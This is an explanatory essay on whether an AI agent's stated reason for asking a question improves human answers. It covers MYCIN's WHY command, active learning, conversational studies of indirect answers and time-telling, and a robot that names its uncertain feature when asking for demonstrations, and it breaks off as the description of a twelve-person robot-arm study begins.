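# Explaining why an agent asks: do justified questions get better human answers?

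## What it means for an agent to explain its question

Robots, image classifiers and advisory programs often lack information that a person has, and they get it by asking. Such a request for input is a *query*. In many queries, the person sees only the question, while others include a *justification*, which is whatever the agent states about why it is asking.

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections, could ask a question with or without an explanation. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation whose fifteenth question is in the bare form: "Is the patient's illness with ORGANISM-1 a hospital-acquired infection?" If the physician typed WHY instead of an answer, the program added that the answer would help determine the organism's category, meaning the group of bacteria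 it belongs to.

Suppose a patient fell ill on the second day of a hospital stay. Whether the infection counts as hospital-acquired is a judgement call. A physician who knows that the program is trying to identify a bacterium may think about where the patient probably caught it, while one who sees only the question may count the days since admission. The explanation may also leave her answer unchanged and only make her feel better about the program, or it may bias her towards the answer that fits a diagnosis she already suspects.

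Researchers have defended several views on whether people answer better when an agent gives its reason for asking: that the reason makes the answer more useful, that it directs the person's attention, that it supplies facts the person lacked, that it mostly affects willingness and trust, and that it biases or burdens the person. Some of these views are compatible, since justifications can contain different things and "better" can mean different things.

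### Kinds of query, and how a learner picks one

The most familiar kind of query asks for a label, such as whether an email is spam or a scan shows a tumour. A feature query asks which aspects of a case matter, for instance whether a robot should take into account how close a cup is to the edge of the table. In a demonstration query, the agent asks to see the task done, often by having someone guide the robot's arm through it. A request for help asks a person to do something the agent cannot, or to take over a decision. Researchers call it deferral when a model hands a whole case to a person.

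A preference query shows a person two behaviours and asks which is better. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) uses such queries to train a car-racing program. The person watches two short clips of driving and picks the first, the second or neither. The program uses many of these choices to fit a reward function, which gives behaviour a numerical score. If the two clips have total scores R₁ and R₂, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that the person picks the first as exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). The program adjusts the scores until these probabilities match people's choices.

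A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. A demonstration carries far more, but the learner has to guess which parts of it were deliberate.

Answering questions takes people's time, so a learner should select its questions carefully. *Active learning* is machine learning in which the learner chooses which questions to ask a person. The simplest policy is to ask where the learner is least sure. If the learner assigns probability p to a yes on a yes-or-no question, the standard measure of its uncertainty is the entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.29 bits at p = 0.95, so the learner asks about the first case and not the second. Other policies pick the case on which the predictions of several candidate models differ most, or the one whose answer would change the model most on average.

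An answer carries less information when people make mistakes. If a person answers wrongly with probability e, the answer to an even-odds question carries 1 − H(e) bits, which is about 0.53 at an error rate of 10% and about 0.28 at 20%. So halving the error rate from 20% to 10% nearly doubles the information in each answer. Adding a sentence of justification takes little effort by comparison, so it is worth testing whether it helps. There is also reason to expect more errors on the questions a learner asks, because the cases that leave it unsure, such as a blurred photograph or a borderline scan, are often hard for people too.

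MYCIN used each reply only for the patient at hand and did not improve its rules from it, so it was not an active learner in this sense. But its designers faced the same problem of choosing what to ask. David Poole and Alan Mackworth explain in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (under *Querying Users and Other Knowledge Sources*) that users know the details of a particular case but typically do not know which of them are relevant or what vocabulary to use. MYCIN's designers therefore had the program ask the questions, so that the physician could mostly reply in a word.

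*The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, an account by members of the project, reports that physicians complained that MYCIN did not ask questions in the order they were used to. They expected to discuss the site, timing and method of collection of a culture as soon as anyone mentioned it. The designers therefore had the program ask a fixed set of questions whenever a new culture or organism came up, accepting that some of the answers might be unnecessary. They also wrote rules to hold back questions that would look odd, such as one about an unusual kind of skin lesion when nothing else yet pointed to the bacterium that causes it. When a program chooses questions by a criterion the person cannot see, the questions can look arbitrary even if the criterion is sound. Designers can respond by changing the questions, as they did here, or by having the program explain them.

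### What a justification can contain

Five different things can go into a justification. The wording in the table is invented, and attaches each of them to MYCIN's fifteenth question.

| Content | What the program might add |
| --- | --- |
| The purpose of the answer | "The answer will help to determine the category of the organism." |
| What the agent is uncertain about | "The tests so far do not settle whether this is one of the Enterobacteriaceae." |
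| The agent's situation | "I have the laboratory results but not the admission notes." |
| Its current guess | "I expect the answer to be no." |
| What will follow from the answer | "If the answer is no, I will recommend a drug that covers this group." |

An agent's purpose in asking is easy to confuse with its uncertainty. A robot may ask for a demonstration to learn to lay a table, but be unsure only about how high to carry the cups. "I am learning to lay the table" and "I do not know how high to carry the cups" would probably draw the person's attention to different things, and some robots already state their uncertainty in the second way. The agent's situation matters most when the person is somewhere else and cannot see what the agent can see or reach.

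Of these five, only the current guess proposes an answer, so it risks *anchoring*, the pull of a suggested answer on a person's own judgement. Telling people what will follow from their answer carries a different risk. A physician who learns that a "no" will trigger a certain drug may start answering whether she wants that drug instead of the question she was asked. An experiment that compares "explanation" with "no explanation" tests only whichever of the five its explanation included, and there is no strong reason to expect the result to hold for the others.

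A justification of a query also differs from an *explanation of a prediction*, which is an account of why a model favours a particular output. A heat map laid over a scan may show which pixels pushed a classifier towards "malignant", but the radiologist cannot learn from it why the classifier sent her this scan out of ten thousand. The reason could be that the model scored two diagnoses almost equally, that a random audit picked the scan, or that hospital rules require a human signature on every malignant finding. An explanation of a prediction may accompany a query and may well influence the answer, but a person can understand it fully and still not know what the answer is for.

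Kazantzidis and colleagues use "justifications" in a third sense, to mean reasons that the person rather than the agent gives for a choice. In the simplest scheme they describe, the person says which of two actions is better and whether either is unsafe. A preference for the first action is labelled 1 in the training data if the person prefers it because the second is unsafe, and 0.75 if they prefer it on ordinary grounds. The same choice therefore has a stronger effect on training when the reason is safety. Under the formula given earlier, a label of 0.75 fits best when the first action scores about 1.1 points (the natural logarithm of 3) above the second, whereas a label of 1 keeps pushing the two scores apart for as long as training continues.

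Guan, Verma and colleagues (2021) do something similar with pictures in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent plays a video game and asks a person to mark its actions as good or bad. The person also points out the objects on the screen that matter to that judgment. The training procedure blurs everything else and penalises the model if the blurring changes its evaluation of the actions. With this help, the agent needed over 30% fewer human signals. This result is not evidence that agents should explain their questions, because the agent in this experiment didn't explain its own.

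### How MYCIN answered WHY

According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the MYCIN project, the WHY command began as a debugging command called RULE. Edward Shortliffe had added RULE, which displayed the rule under consideration as LISP code. The group recognised that the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a physician, so they built a translator. Randall Davis then renamed the command WHY and had the program record its goals so that the user could ask WHY repeatedly.

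The record was useful because MYCIN worked by *backward chaining*, starting from what it had to find out and looking for rules that could establish it. Each unknown condition in a rule became a new goal, and the program asked the physician when it reached a goal that no rule could establish. The fifteenth question arose as follows.

1. The goal was the identity of ORGANISM-1. Rule 3 could help to establish it, but one of its conditions needed the organism's category.
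2. The category became a goal. Rule 37 could establish it if four things held: the organism was gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), it was rod-shaped, it was facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen), and the patient had not caught it in hospital.
3. The program had already established the first three. No rule could establish the fourth, so it asked.

The program answered the first WHY with rule 37. It began by restating the question as it had interpreted it, because a bare "why" can mean several things. It then gave the goal (the category), the three established conditions and, separately, the one still to be determined. According to the rule, if the infection was *not* hospital-acquired, there was "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae. The .8 measures how strongly the rule supports its conclusion when its conditions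 definitely hold. The program also listed the rule's second conclusion, weak evidence (.1) for another bacterium.

A second WHY moved up one goal, to why the category mattered. The program answered with rule 3, which used the category to determine the organism's identity. The program had already established that the blood culture came from a sterile source. If the organism also shared a further property with a member of the category, the rule gave strong evidence (.9) that the organism was that member.

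A user who keeps asking a system why it asked a question is eventually led back to their own query. In Poole and Mackworth's toy example, *Why Did the System Ask a Question?*, a program that diagnoses house wiring asks whether a switch is up. When the user repeatedly asks why, the first four answers lead from the switch to one wire, a second wire, a lamp's power supply, and whether the lamp is lit. The program answers the fifth why with "Because that is what you asked me!"

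A companion command, HOW, went down the tree instead. When a user asked how MYCIN had concluded that the organism was facultative, it cited rule 27. When asked the same about the result of the stain, it replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question. WHY justified a question and HOW explained a conclusion, a distinction that the designers drew more clearly in the 1970s than much later work on explanation does.

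The reply to the first WHY contained three of the five contents in the table: the purpose of the answer, the facts the program already had, and the conclusion that one particular answer would support. That conclusion is a lot to tell someone before she answers. The reply did not include a guess at her answer.

It also left out any reason to believe the rule, such as why an infection from outside the hospital should point to this group of bacteria. The project's members later called this missing layer "support knowledge", the causal links that explain why a rule's conclusion follows from its conditions. Dennis Merritt makes the same complaint in Amzi's *Explanation*, a chapter of his textbook on building expert systems in the language Prolog. In his example, a program for car trouble recommends waiting five minutes if the engine turns over, the car will not start and the driver smells petrol.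 When the driver asks why, the program repeats the rule. The advice is right for a flooded engine, but the reply does not explain what a flooded engine is.

### The reasons designers gave for it

The project's retrospective lists five overlapping reasons for having an expert system explain its reasoning: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Poole and Mackworth, under *Knowledge Representation Issues*, give four reasons for letting users ask why a question came up:

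- It raises the user's confidence that the system is working sensibly.
- It helps the designer to cut down the number of questions.
- An irrelevant question usually points to a deeper fault, which the explanation helps to find.
- The user may learn something, as an apprentice learns by asking a master.

The first edition of the textbook has the same list, except that the system should appear "intelligent"; the later edition expands this to "intelligent, transparent and trustworthy". Merritt, who is more sceptical, thinks people probably overestimate the value of explanation to users, who typically just want the answer, but he considers explanation invaluable to developers.

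None of these lists mentions better answers. The closest reason is the one about irrelevant questions, but it concerns improving the program's questions, which happens only after a developer repairs the rules. The retrospective does cite a survey of 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. The survey measured what physicians wanted, and it covered explanation in general rather than the WHY command.

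The omission is probably because many of MYCIN's questions asked for things like the site of a culture or the result of a stain, which the physician could read off the patient's record without needing to know why they were asked. But some questions were matters of judgement, and for these the omission is harder to defend. *Explanation* (1980), a draft chapter on TEIRESIAS, the program in which Davis developed these explanations, gives an example in which the physician has to say whether "a significant number" of the organism were obtained from a culture. What counts as significant is unclear from the question, but the reply to WHY makes it fairly clear that a "yes" would be strong evidence that the organism is causing a disease that needs treatment and is not a contaminant. A physician who had read this would know what standard to apply, and also which answer led towards treatment.

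Data on how physicians used the WHY command could not have shown whether such reasons improved answers, because physicians had to ask for them. The draft chapter recommends doing so when a question "seems inappropriate". Those who typed WHY were therefore more likely to be puzzled already and to be facing strange questions, and comparing their answers with everyone else's would mostly have measured those differences. A fair test has to assign the justification at random, or give it to everyone in one condition and nobody in another. Controlled experiments on explained questions in expert systems came later.

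### What studies measure

When the experimenter knows the true answer, as with a scan followed up by a biopsy, the natural measure is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. Accuracy is not straightforward to measure for preferences, because there is no fact about which style of driving someone ought to like. Researchers then use indirect checks, such as whether people give the same answer twice, or they assign participants a goal in advance and see whether their choices serve it.

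Gain to the learner is how much the model or robot improves from the answers, or how few answers it needs to reach a given level. It overlaps with accuracy but also depends on the algorithm. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, the agent needed fewer human signals because each one came with more information, and the good-or-bad verdicts did not have to become more accurate. An agent that explains its question can benefit in a similar way. A robot that has just asked about the height of the cup can assume that the person took care over height and interpret the demonstration accordingly, so it may learn more from the same movement the person would have made anyway. *Response quality*, in the sense of how accurate an answer is or how much it helps the agent reach the right conclusion, covers both measures, so it helps to check which one a study used and whether the improvement came from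 the person or the algorithm.

Willingness is whether people answer and how long they keep answering. Trust is harder to measure. Some experimenters ask people to rate it on a questionnaire, and others record how often people follow the system's recommendations. The two measures can give different results, and a high score on either is desirable only if the system deserves the trust.

Researchers can also measure the time and mental effort a person spends. Time is easy to record. Mental effort is usually measured with the NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988 for research on aviation and other demanding work. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well people think they performed. Respondents rate each from 0 to 100. In the original version, they also compare all fifteen pairs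 of scales and choose which scale in each pair contributed more to the workload. These choices set the weights in the overall score, but many researchers skip this step and take a plain average. Both versions measure how hard the work felt, so someone who has stopped thinking and accepts the machine's suggestion may report a low workload.

A justification can easily improve one of these measures while worsening another. It takes time to read, so it can improve answers but slow people down. A justification that reveals the agent's guess can make people answer faster, but wrongly whenever the guess is wrong. Even willingness and accuracy can conflict, because a reason that persuades more people to answer also changes who is answering.

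In an invented example, an agent asks each of 100 people a different yes-or-no question and considers both answers equally likely beforehand. Without a justification, 40 people answer, 36 of them correctly. With one, 70 answer, 56 of them correctly, perhaps because the justification persuaded people who knew less about the matter to reply. The justification increases replies by 75% and yields 20 more correct answers, but accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. By the formula for answers with errors, the agent gets about 21 bits of information without the justification and a little over 19 with it. A study that counted replies, or even correct replies, would favour the justification, even though the agent learns slightly more without it.

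## The case that knowing the purpose of a question makes the answer more useful

One argument for having an agent state its reason for asking is that people try to meet the need behind a question as well as answer its wording. Knowing the reason lets them choose an answer that serves the need without having to guess what it is. The argument comes from the study of conversation, and in the experiments behind it, a person asks the questions.

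Hobbs and Robinson (1979), in *Why Ask?*, studied indirect answers in conversations about practical tasks. Some answers addressed the question in a roundabout way, others denied an assumption behind it, and others served the asker's larger goal. If someone asks where the stepladder is because they want to change a light bulb, the most helpful reply may be that the bulb is working again. Walker, Drew and Local (2011) found that people often treat a bare "yes" or "no" to a yes-or-no question as inadequate and press for more.

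### What merchants told a caller

In *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, Clark (1979) reports five experiments in which a caller asked each of 950 merchants around San Francisco a question and wrote down the reply. Clark was studying indirect requests, in which a speaker asks for one thing by asking a question about another. "Do you know the time?" is literally a question about what someone knows, but most people hear it as a request for the time.

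The caller asked 30 shops, "Do you close before seven tonight?" A yes or no would have answered the question, but 25 told her when they closed.

She also asked 200 restaurants about credit cards, using four different wordings. When she named a card (Master Charge or American Express), 52 restaurants accepted it. All 52 also took other cards, but only two listed them. When she asked "Do you accept credit cards?", just over half of the restaurants that accepted them told her which ones. When she asked about "any kinds of credit cards", about 90% did.

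Clark explains the difference by the plan that each wording suggests. The caller presumably wants to decide whether to eat at the restaurant, so she needs to know how she could pay, and therefore whether it takes a card she owns. Someone with a single card would ask about that card, and a yes is all she needs. Someone with all five cards then in use would ask about credit cards in general. "Any kinds of" suggests that she has several but not all, so a list would help her. Restaurants that took no cards often addressed the broader question of how she could pay. When asked about cards in general, 38% of them mentioned personal cheques. One restaurateur said that they accepted credit cards but were closed that night.

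The merchants in these calls had to infer the purpose, but in another experiment the caller stated it. She asked 100 liquor merchants whether a fifth of Jim Beam (a bottle of bourbon holding a fifth of a gallon) cost more than $5. She first told half of them "I want to buy some bourbon" and the other half "I've got $5 to spend". Someone with only $5 has a reason to want the yes or no. Excluding a few merchants who misunderstood or could not help, 50% gave a yes or no after the first statement and 67% did after the second.

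This is weak evidence that stating a purpose improves answers. The difference passes a one-sided significance test but would not pass a two-sided test at the usual threshold. The replies also differed more in form than in usefulness. Because of a state pricing law, nearly every store in California sold the bottle for between $5.59 and $5.79, so a merchant who named only the price also told the caller that $5 was not enough. In both conditions, about two-thirds of the merchants named the price.

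In an earlier experiment, Clark's caller had asked 100 other liquor merchants the same question without any introduction, sometimes with $6 in place of $5, and 54% of them gave a yes or no. The other opening, "I want to buy some bourbon", therefore made no visible difference. One would expect this, since most people who call a liquor store to ask the price of bourbon want to buy some.

### Asking strangers the time

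*Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time* (Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber, 2002) provides better evidence, using a simpler question. The researchers had experimenters ask strangers in France for the time and counted how many rounded it to the nearest five minutes. The study tested relevance theory, which holds that helpful speakers aim to be relevant and are strictly accurate only as far as relevance requires.

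In the technical sense used in *Testing the cognitive and the communicative principles of relevance* (Van der Henst and Sperber, 2004), an utterance is more relevant the more it improves the listener's knowledge and the less effort it takes to process. In the paper's example, a traveller wants the next train to Bordeaux. "It is at 3:24" is more relevant than "it is after 3" because more follows from it. It is also more relevant than "it is 36 minutes before 4", which has the same implications but requires a subtraction to work them out. Speakers aim for the most relevant utterance that their abilities and preferences allow.

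By this standard, an answer that carries more bits isn't always better. A time given to the minute picks out one of 60 possibilities in the hour, and a time rounded to five minutes picks out one of 12, so the precise answer carries about 2.3 (log₂ 5) more bits. If it is 3:08 and the stranger has an appointment at 3:30, he has no use for those extra bits, and "ten past" is easier to take in.

The experimenters did not look at people's watches, so they could not tell who had rounded. But a fifth of all times fall on a multiple of five even without rounding, so they estimated the share of rounders as (P − 20) / 80, where P is the percentage of answers on a multiple of five.

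| Experiment | Condition | Answers counted | On a multiple of five | Estimated rounders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: male science students, Paris | Analogue watch | 49 | 98% | 97% |
| 1: male science students, Paris | Digital watch | 38 | 65.8% | 57% |
| 2: shopping centre, Lille | No reason given | 44 | 95.5% | 94% |
| 2: shopping centre, Lille | "My watch is going wrong" | 42 | 59.5% | 49% |
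| 3: Luxembourg Gardens, Paris | Appointment 16 to 30 minutes away | 40 | 97.5% | 97% |
| 3: Luxembourg Gardens, Paris | Appointment 0 to 14 minutes away | 59 | 79.7% | 75% |

The first experiment addresses the suspicion that people round the time out of laziness. Someone with a digital watch can simply read out the display, so rounding takes an extra step, but more than half of these students still rounded. Van der Henst and colleagues take this to mean that the students were doing a little extra work to spare the listener effort.

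In the second experiment, the experimenter approached people wearing analogue watches and either simply asked for the time or also held up a wristwatch and said it was going wrong. The estimated share of people who rounded the time was 94% without the explanation and 49% with it, a gap too big to put down to chance. This is the clearest case in this literature of a stated purpose changing the answer to an otherwise identical question.

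In the third experiment, everyone heard a reason of the same form, "I have an appointment at" a certain time, but the time left until the appointment varied. With more than a quarter of an hour to go, when a minute either way hardly matters, 97% of people rounded, about as many as when the experimenter in Lille gave no reason. With less than a quarter of an hour to go, 75% rounded. People became more precise when the reason implied that the minutes mattered, not simply because they were given a reason. This partly answers the objections that the broken watch aroused sympathy, or that any reason would have made people try harder. The effect is smaller than in Lille, but it is harder to attribute to the experimenters' manner, because the two who asked did not know what the study was about.

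These experiments measure precision, not accuracy. Nobody checked whether the watches were right. If a watch runs four minutes slow, "3:08" is more precise than a rounded answer but may be no better for setting another watch. Van der Henst and colleagues suggest that caution about such errors, along with some laziness, explains why about half the people in Lille still rounded after hearing about the broken watch.

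Gibbs and Bryant (2008), in *Striving for optimal relevance when answering questions*, ran four more experiments on real-life answers to "Do you have the time?" and similarly concluded that a rounded time is often the most relevant answer. They also analysed the "uh"s, "um"s and pauses in the replies and argue that these help the listener, for instance by signalling that a rounded answer is good enough.

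Listeners seem to judge answers by the same standard. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Solt and colleagues (2025) in which a character, Jamie, states a cost either to an insurance agent or to a friend who is casually thinking of buying a bicycle. Participants rated Jamie as more helpful and more competent for giving a precise figure than an approximate one, and the difference was larger with the insurance agent. The value of precision therefore depends on why the person is asking, and someone who doesn't know whether the asker is more like the agent or the friend cannot tell how precise to be.

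### A model of the answerer

Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2015), in *Why do you ask? Good questions provoke informative answers*, turned this account into a formal model within the Rational Speech Act framework. In this framework, speakers choose their words by reasoning about how listeners will interpret them, and listeners interpret words by reasoning about how speakers choose them. According to *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021), this reasoning starts from an imaginary literal listener, who rules out the possibilities that the utterance makes false. The speaker then chooses her words with such a listener in mind.

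For questions, the reasoning has two steps. The answerer first infers what the asker is after. If g is a possible goal and q the question, then by Bayes' rule

P(g | q) ∝ P(q | g) × P(g)

where P(g) is how common the goal is and P(q | g) is how likely someone with that goal would be to ask this question. This is the inference Clark attributed to the restaurateurs: a caller with one credit card is more likely to name it, so a question that names a card points to a caller who has only that one. The answerer then weighs up each possible answer a, which in simplified form comes to

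value(a) = Σ P(g | q) × U(a, g) − C(a)

where the sum runs over the possible goals, U(a, g) is how useful the answer would be for goal g, and C(a) is what it costs to give. A stated purpose replaces the guess P(g | q) with something close to certainty.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that telling a stranger the time to the minute takes a speaker 1 unit more effort than rounding it. The extra precision is worth 10 units to someone setting a watch and 0 to anyone else. If the speaker thinks there is a 5% chance that the stranger is setting a watch, the expected value of being precise is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units. That is less than the extra effort, so she rounds. If the stranger says he is setting his watch, the value is 10 units and she gives him the time to the minute.

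The answer changes when the probability that the asker needs the exact minute passes 10%, where the expected value of precision equals the effort it takes. A stated purpose matters only if it moves the answerer's estimate past that point. On a station platform, she might already put the probability at 30%. The expected value of precision is then 3, so she gives the exact minute without needing an explanation.

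Not giving a reason is also informative in this model. Suppose four out of five people who are setting a watch mention it, and nobody else does. Among people who ask without giving a reason, the share who are setting a watch is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.95), or about 1%, down from 5%. The more common it is to mention unusual purposes, the more confidently people will assume that an unexplained question has an ordinary one, so askers with unusual purposes have the most to lose by not explaining them.

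The example is too simple to fit the French data, because it predicts that everyone who hears about the broken watch will be precise, and about half were not. One way to fix this is to let speakers doubt their own watches. A speaker who thinks hers has only a 5% chance of being right to the minute will again expect precision to be worth 0.5, however clear the purpose is. The students with digital watches are harder to explain, because precision took them no extra effort and most of them still rounded. The example would have to count the listener's effort as well as the speaker's, in line with relevance theory.

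In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, Tsvilodub, Franke, Hawkins and Goodman (2023) report two experiments in which people often added information to a yes or no answer. The added information depended on what would be relevant to the questioner's goals, and it changed with the situation in which the question came up. Most of the language models they tested, which are now old, did not adjust their answers as people did.

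### Would it work for a machine?

Guessing someone's purpose takes background knowledge. A stranger asked for the time in a park knows that most appointments begin on the hour or half hour, and a restaurateur knows why people call to ask about credit cards. Few people know as much about a classifier or a robot, so they may not know whether it can use a precise number, a "probably", or a remark that the question is badly put.

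Suppose a program asks someone to mark every bicycle in a set of street photographs, and one photograph shows a bicycle strapped to the roof of a car. If the labels will train a car to brake for cyclists, it might be best to leave this bicycle unmarked, but if the program is estimating how many people own bicycles, it should be marked. A colleague would probably have mentioned the project beforehand, but the program may have given only the instruction. The person will then probably guess the purpose poorly, so stating it can improve the answer more than it could in Lille. Physicians had to make the same kind of guess when MYCIN asked about a "significant number" of organisms.

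There are also reasons to expect a smaller benefit from stating a purpose when a machine asks the question. Clark's merchants could reply freely, and much of what made their replies useful was information beyond the literal answer, such as the closing time, which cards they took, or that the restaurant was shut. Many programs accept only a yes, a no or a choice from a menu. A purpose can still help by clarifying a vague question or encouraging more care, but the person has nowhere to put additional information. Answering the need behind the question may even do harm if the program takes the reply literally. A human caller who asks about credit cards and hears "No. Local checks." learns how she can pay, while a program with two buttons records only a no. If the person instead presses yes because the customer will be able to pay, the program records a false answer.

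People may also doubt that the machine has any purpose in asking. A question on a screen can look like one more field in an old form, and someone who sees it that way will think there is almost no chance that precision matters. Stating the purpose should help her more than someone who already assumed there was one, provided she believes it. Her belief matters most when the question takes real work to answer. In the time-telling example, she needs to think the statement only 10% likely to be true for precision to be worth the effort. But if the effort is 6 instead of 1, because she has to find a file or reopen a scan, she needs to think it more likely true than not.

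Doubts about a speaker change how people interpret what is said. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) report that people normally rely more on fine-grained statements than on coarse ones, but not when they have reason to question the speaker's cooperation, expertise or trustworthiness. The finding concerns people who receive information, not people who provide it. If it applies to both, someone who doubts that a program's question is genuine may stop looking for clues in its wording about what the program needs.

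The conversational account also assumes that the answerer wants the asker to succeed. Benz's *Questions, Plans, and the Utility of Answers*, which derives a related measure of an answer's usefulness from game theory, makes this explicit by treating the two as having fully coordinated preferences. This assumption helps explain why a partial answer is sometimes as good as a complete one. For example, a tourist who asks where he can buy a newspaper needs to know of only one shop. The assumption is reasonable for a merchant and a potential customer, but less reasonable for someone who labels images at a fixed price per hundred. If she gives the program's benefit a twentieth of the weight in the example, a stated purpose makes precision worth 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 to her. She still rounds because she understands the purpose but doesn't care enough about it. If a stated purpose has no effect in an experiment,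 then, the explanation may have told people nothing new or they may have had no stake in the outcome, and these problems call for different remedies.

This account gives no reason to expect that stating the purpose will improve answers when the purpose is already obvious or the person only has to read the answer off a record. For instance, it made no difference when the caller said she wanted to buy bourbon. The account also predicts no benefit from a sentence that has only the form of a reason, since the person can't infer a goal from it. Facts about a robot's surroundings can help in a different way, by giving the person information she needs to answer at all.

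The experiment with the appointments suggests how to test the account on machines. Giving every participant a purpose and varying only what it implies would be better than comparing explained questions with unexplained ones, which can't show whether people responded to the purpose or simply to being given a reason. In the bicycle example, half the participants would read that the labels are for a braking system, and the other half that they are for counting bicycle owners. If people answer with the purpose in mind, the two groups should agree about a bicycle ridden down the street but disagree about the one on the roof.

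## The case that naming an uncertainty improves demonstrations

A stated purpose helps people who do not know what the asker needs, but someone can know exactly what a robot should learn and still teach it badly. Suppose a woman guides a robot's arm across her table to show it how to carry a mug of coffee. She wants the mug to stay upright, close to the table, and away from her laptop and other people. If she concentrates on not spilling the coffee, the mug may pass close to the laptop in one demonstration and far from it in the next.

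It might help to tell her that the robot is uncertain what to do about the laptop. She may not manage to attend to four things at once while moving the arm, but she can attend to the laptop if she knows it is the problem. On this view, the agent should state its uncertainty rather than its purpose, because she already knows that the robot is learning to carry coffee.

*Here's What I've Learned* (2021) proposes that robots choose questions that reveal what they have learned and which aspects of the task they are still unsure about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had the robot name the uncertain aspect in plain language and tested whether people then taught it better. This makes their study the most direct evidence on this view.

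### Why an inconsistent demonstration is ambiguous

The robot's reward function adds up four *features*, which are measurable aspects of a movement:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄

Here f₁ could be the mug's distance from the laptop, summed over the whole movement, and w₁ is how much that distance matters to the person. The other features are the mug's distance from people, its height above the table and its tilt, each scaled so that a higher value is better.

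The robot can measure the features, but it has to infer the w's from the demonstrations. The standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people are more likely to demonstrate a path the higher its reward. It typically uses a single number for how reliably they do so, and that number applies to every feature alike. Merker and colleagues replace it with a separate *rationality weight* for each feature, a number for how strongly that feature influenced the demonstration:

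P(path) ∝ exp(b₁w₁f₁ + b₂w₂f₂ + b₃w₃f₃ + b₄w₄f₄)

The higher b₁ is, the more reliably the person took the laptop into account. At zero, she moved the arm as if the laptop were not there.

When the mug's distance from the laptop varies widely, the laptop may not matter to the person (w₁ is near zero), or it may matter but she was not thinking about it (b₁ is near zero). Because b₁ and w₁ appear only as a product, both cases lead to the same demonstrations, and more demonstrations of the same kind will not distinguish them. An *underspecified feature* is one that matters to the person but that her demonstrations conveyed poorly.

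A robot that misjudges how attentive a teacher is can learn the wrong weight, as an invented example shows. Suppose two paths are identical except that one keeps farther from the laptop and so scores 1 unit higher on f₁, and suppose the true w₁ is 2. An attentive teacher with b₁ = 1 will choose the farther path about 7.4 (e²) times as often as the nearer one. A distracted teacher with b₁ = 0.1 will choose it only about 1.2 (e^0.2) times as often. A robot that assumes full attention will infer from the distracted teacher's demonstrations that w₁ is 0.2, a tenth of its true value, and may later carry coffee too close to the laptop. A robot that knows b₁ is 0.1 will infer the correct w₁ from the same demonstrations.

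A learner that assumes a person notices everything can also fail to explain that person's behavior. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), researchers simulated 100 drives by an artificial driver with limited attention. They then fitted a model that assumed the driver noticed everything, adjusting its rewards, randomness and foresight to match the drives. Even the best fit did not capture how the driver behaved.

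### How the robot chooses what to ask about

People tend to be consistent about features they care about and attend to, so Merker and colleagues have the robot look for inconsistency. It measures how much each feature varies across the initial demonstrations. A raw variance means little on its own, because some features vary more than others whatever the teacher does. The researchers therefore simulated demonstrators who attended to every possible combination of features, and recorded how much each feature varied when the demonstrator attended to it and when she ignored it. The robot uses these two *reference distributions* to look up how probable an observed variance is if the teacher attended to the feature and if she ignored it.

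The robot then compares every possible set of neglected features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two features. The variance in laptop distance is 8 times as probable if the person neglected the laptop, and the variance in tilt is 20 times as probable if she attended to the tilt. The relative weights of the four possibilities are then:

- she neglected only the laptop: 8 × 20 = 160
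- she neglected neither: 1 × 20 = 20
- she neglected both: 8 × 1 = 8
- she neglected only the tilt: 1 × 1 = 1

If all four were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she neglected only the laptop is 160/189, or about 85%, so the robot asks about the laptop.

Features that nobody cares about, such as the distance to an apple on the table, also vary widely. To avoid questions about them, the researchers gave a language model (GPT-5.2) a description of the task and had it label whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary. The robot considers only the features labeled necessary. This also keeps the comparison manageable, since four features allow 16 sets of neglected features and eight allow 256.

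This detection method has two weaknesses. If the laptop is at the far edge of the table, every path stays well away from it, and the variance will be low whether or not the person was thinking about the laptop. The two reference distributions will then look much the same, and the robot will have little evidence to tell the two cases apart. Features can also vary together, because a path that avoids the laptop will often avoid the person using it, but the calculation treats their variances as independent.

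After the robot selects a feature, it uses a template to state "I am uncertain how to handle [feature]" and ask for demonstrations that focus on that feature.

The robot now has two sets of demonstrations and interprets them differently. In the original set, the person probably neglected the laptop, so the robot gives the laptop a low rationality weight and the other features high ones. In the new set, it does the reverse. It then finds the w's that best fit both sets together, so it learns about the laptop mostly from the new demonstrations and about everything else mostly from the old ones.

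In simulation, a teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then up to five more that addressed whatever the robot asked about. The robot learned the right reward faster when it chose which features to ask about by their variance than when it chose them at random. The result was less clear-cut when the teacher had neglected the height above the table. The robot's paths scored well from the start, because paths that satisfied the other three wishes happened to be good on height too, so a robot can end up asking about something it already does properly.

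The researchers programmed the simulated teacher to attend to the features the robot named and no others. The simulation therefore shows that such demonstrations would be useful, but not that people would provide them.

### Twelve people and a robot arm

Merker and colleagues asked 12 people to teach a real robot arm to carry a mug to the edge of a table. They told everyone that the robot was bad at the task and listed the four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, stay away from electronics, and stay away from people. They repeated this list before each condition.

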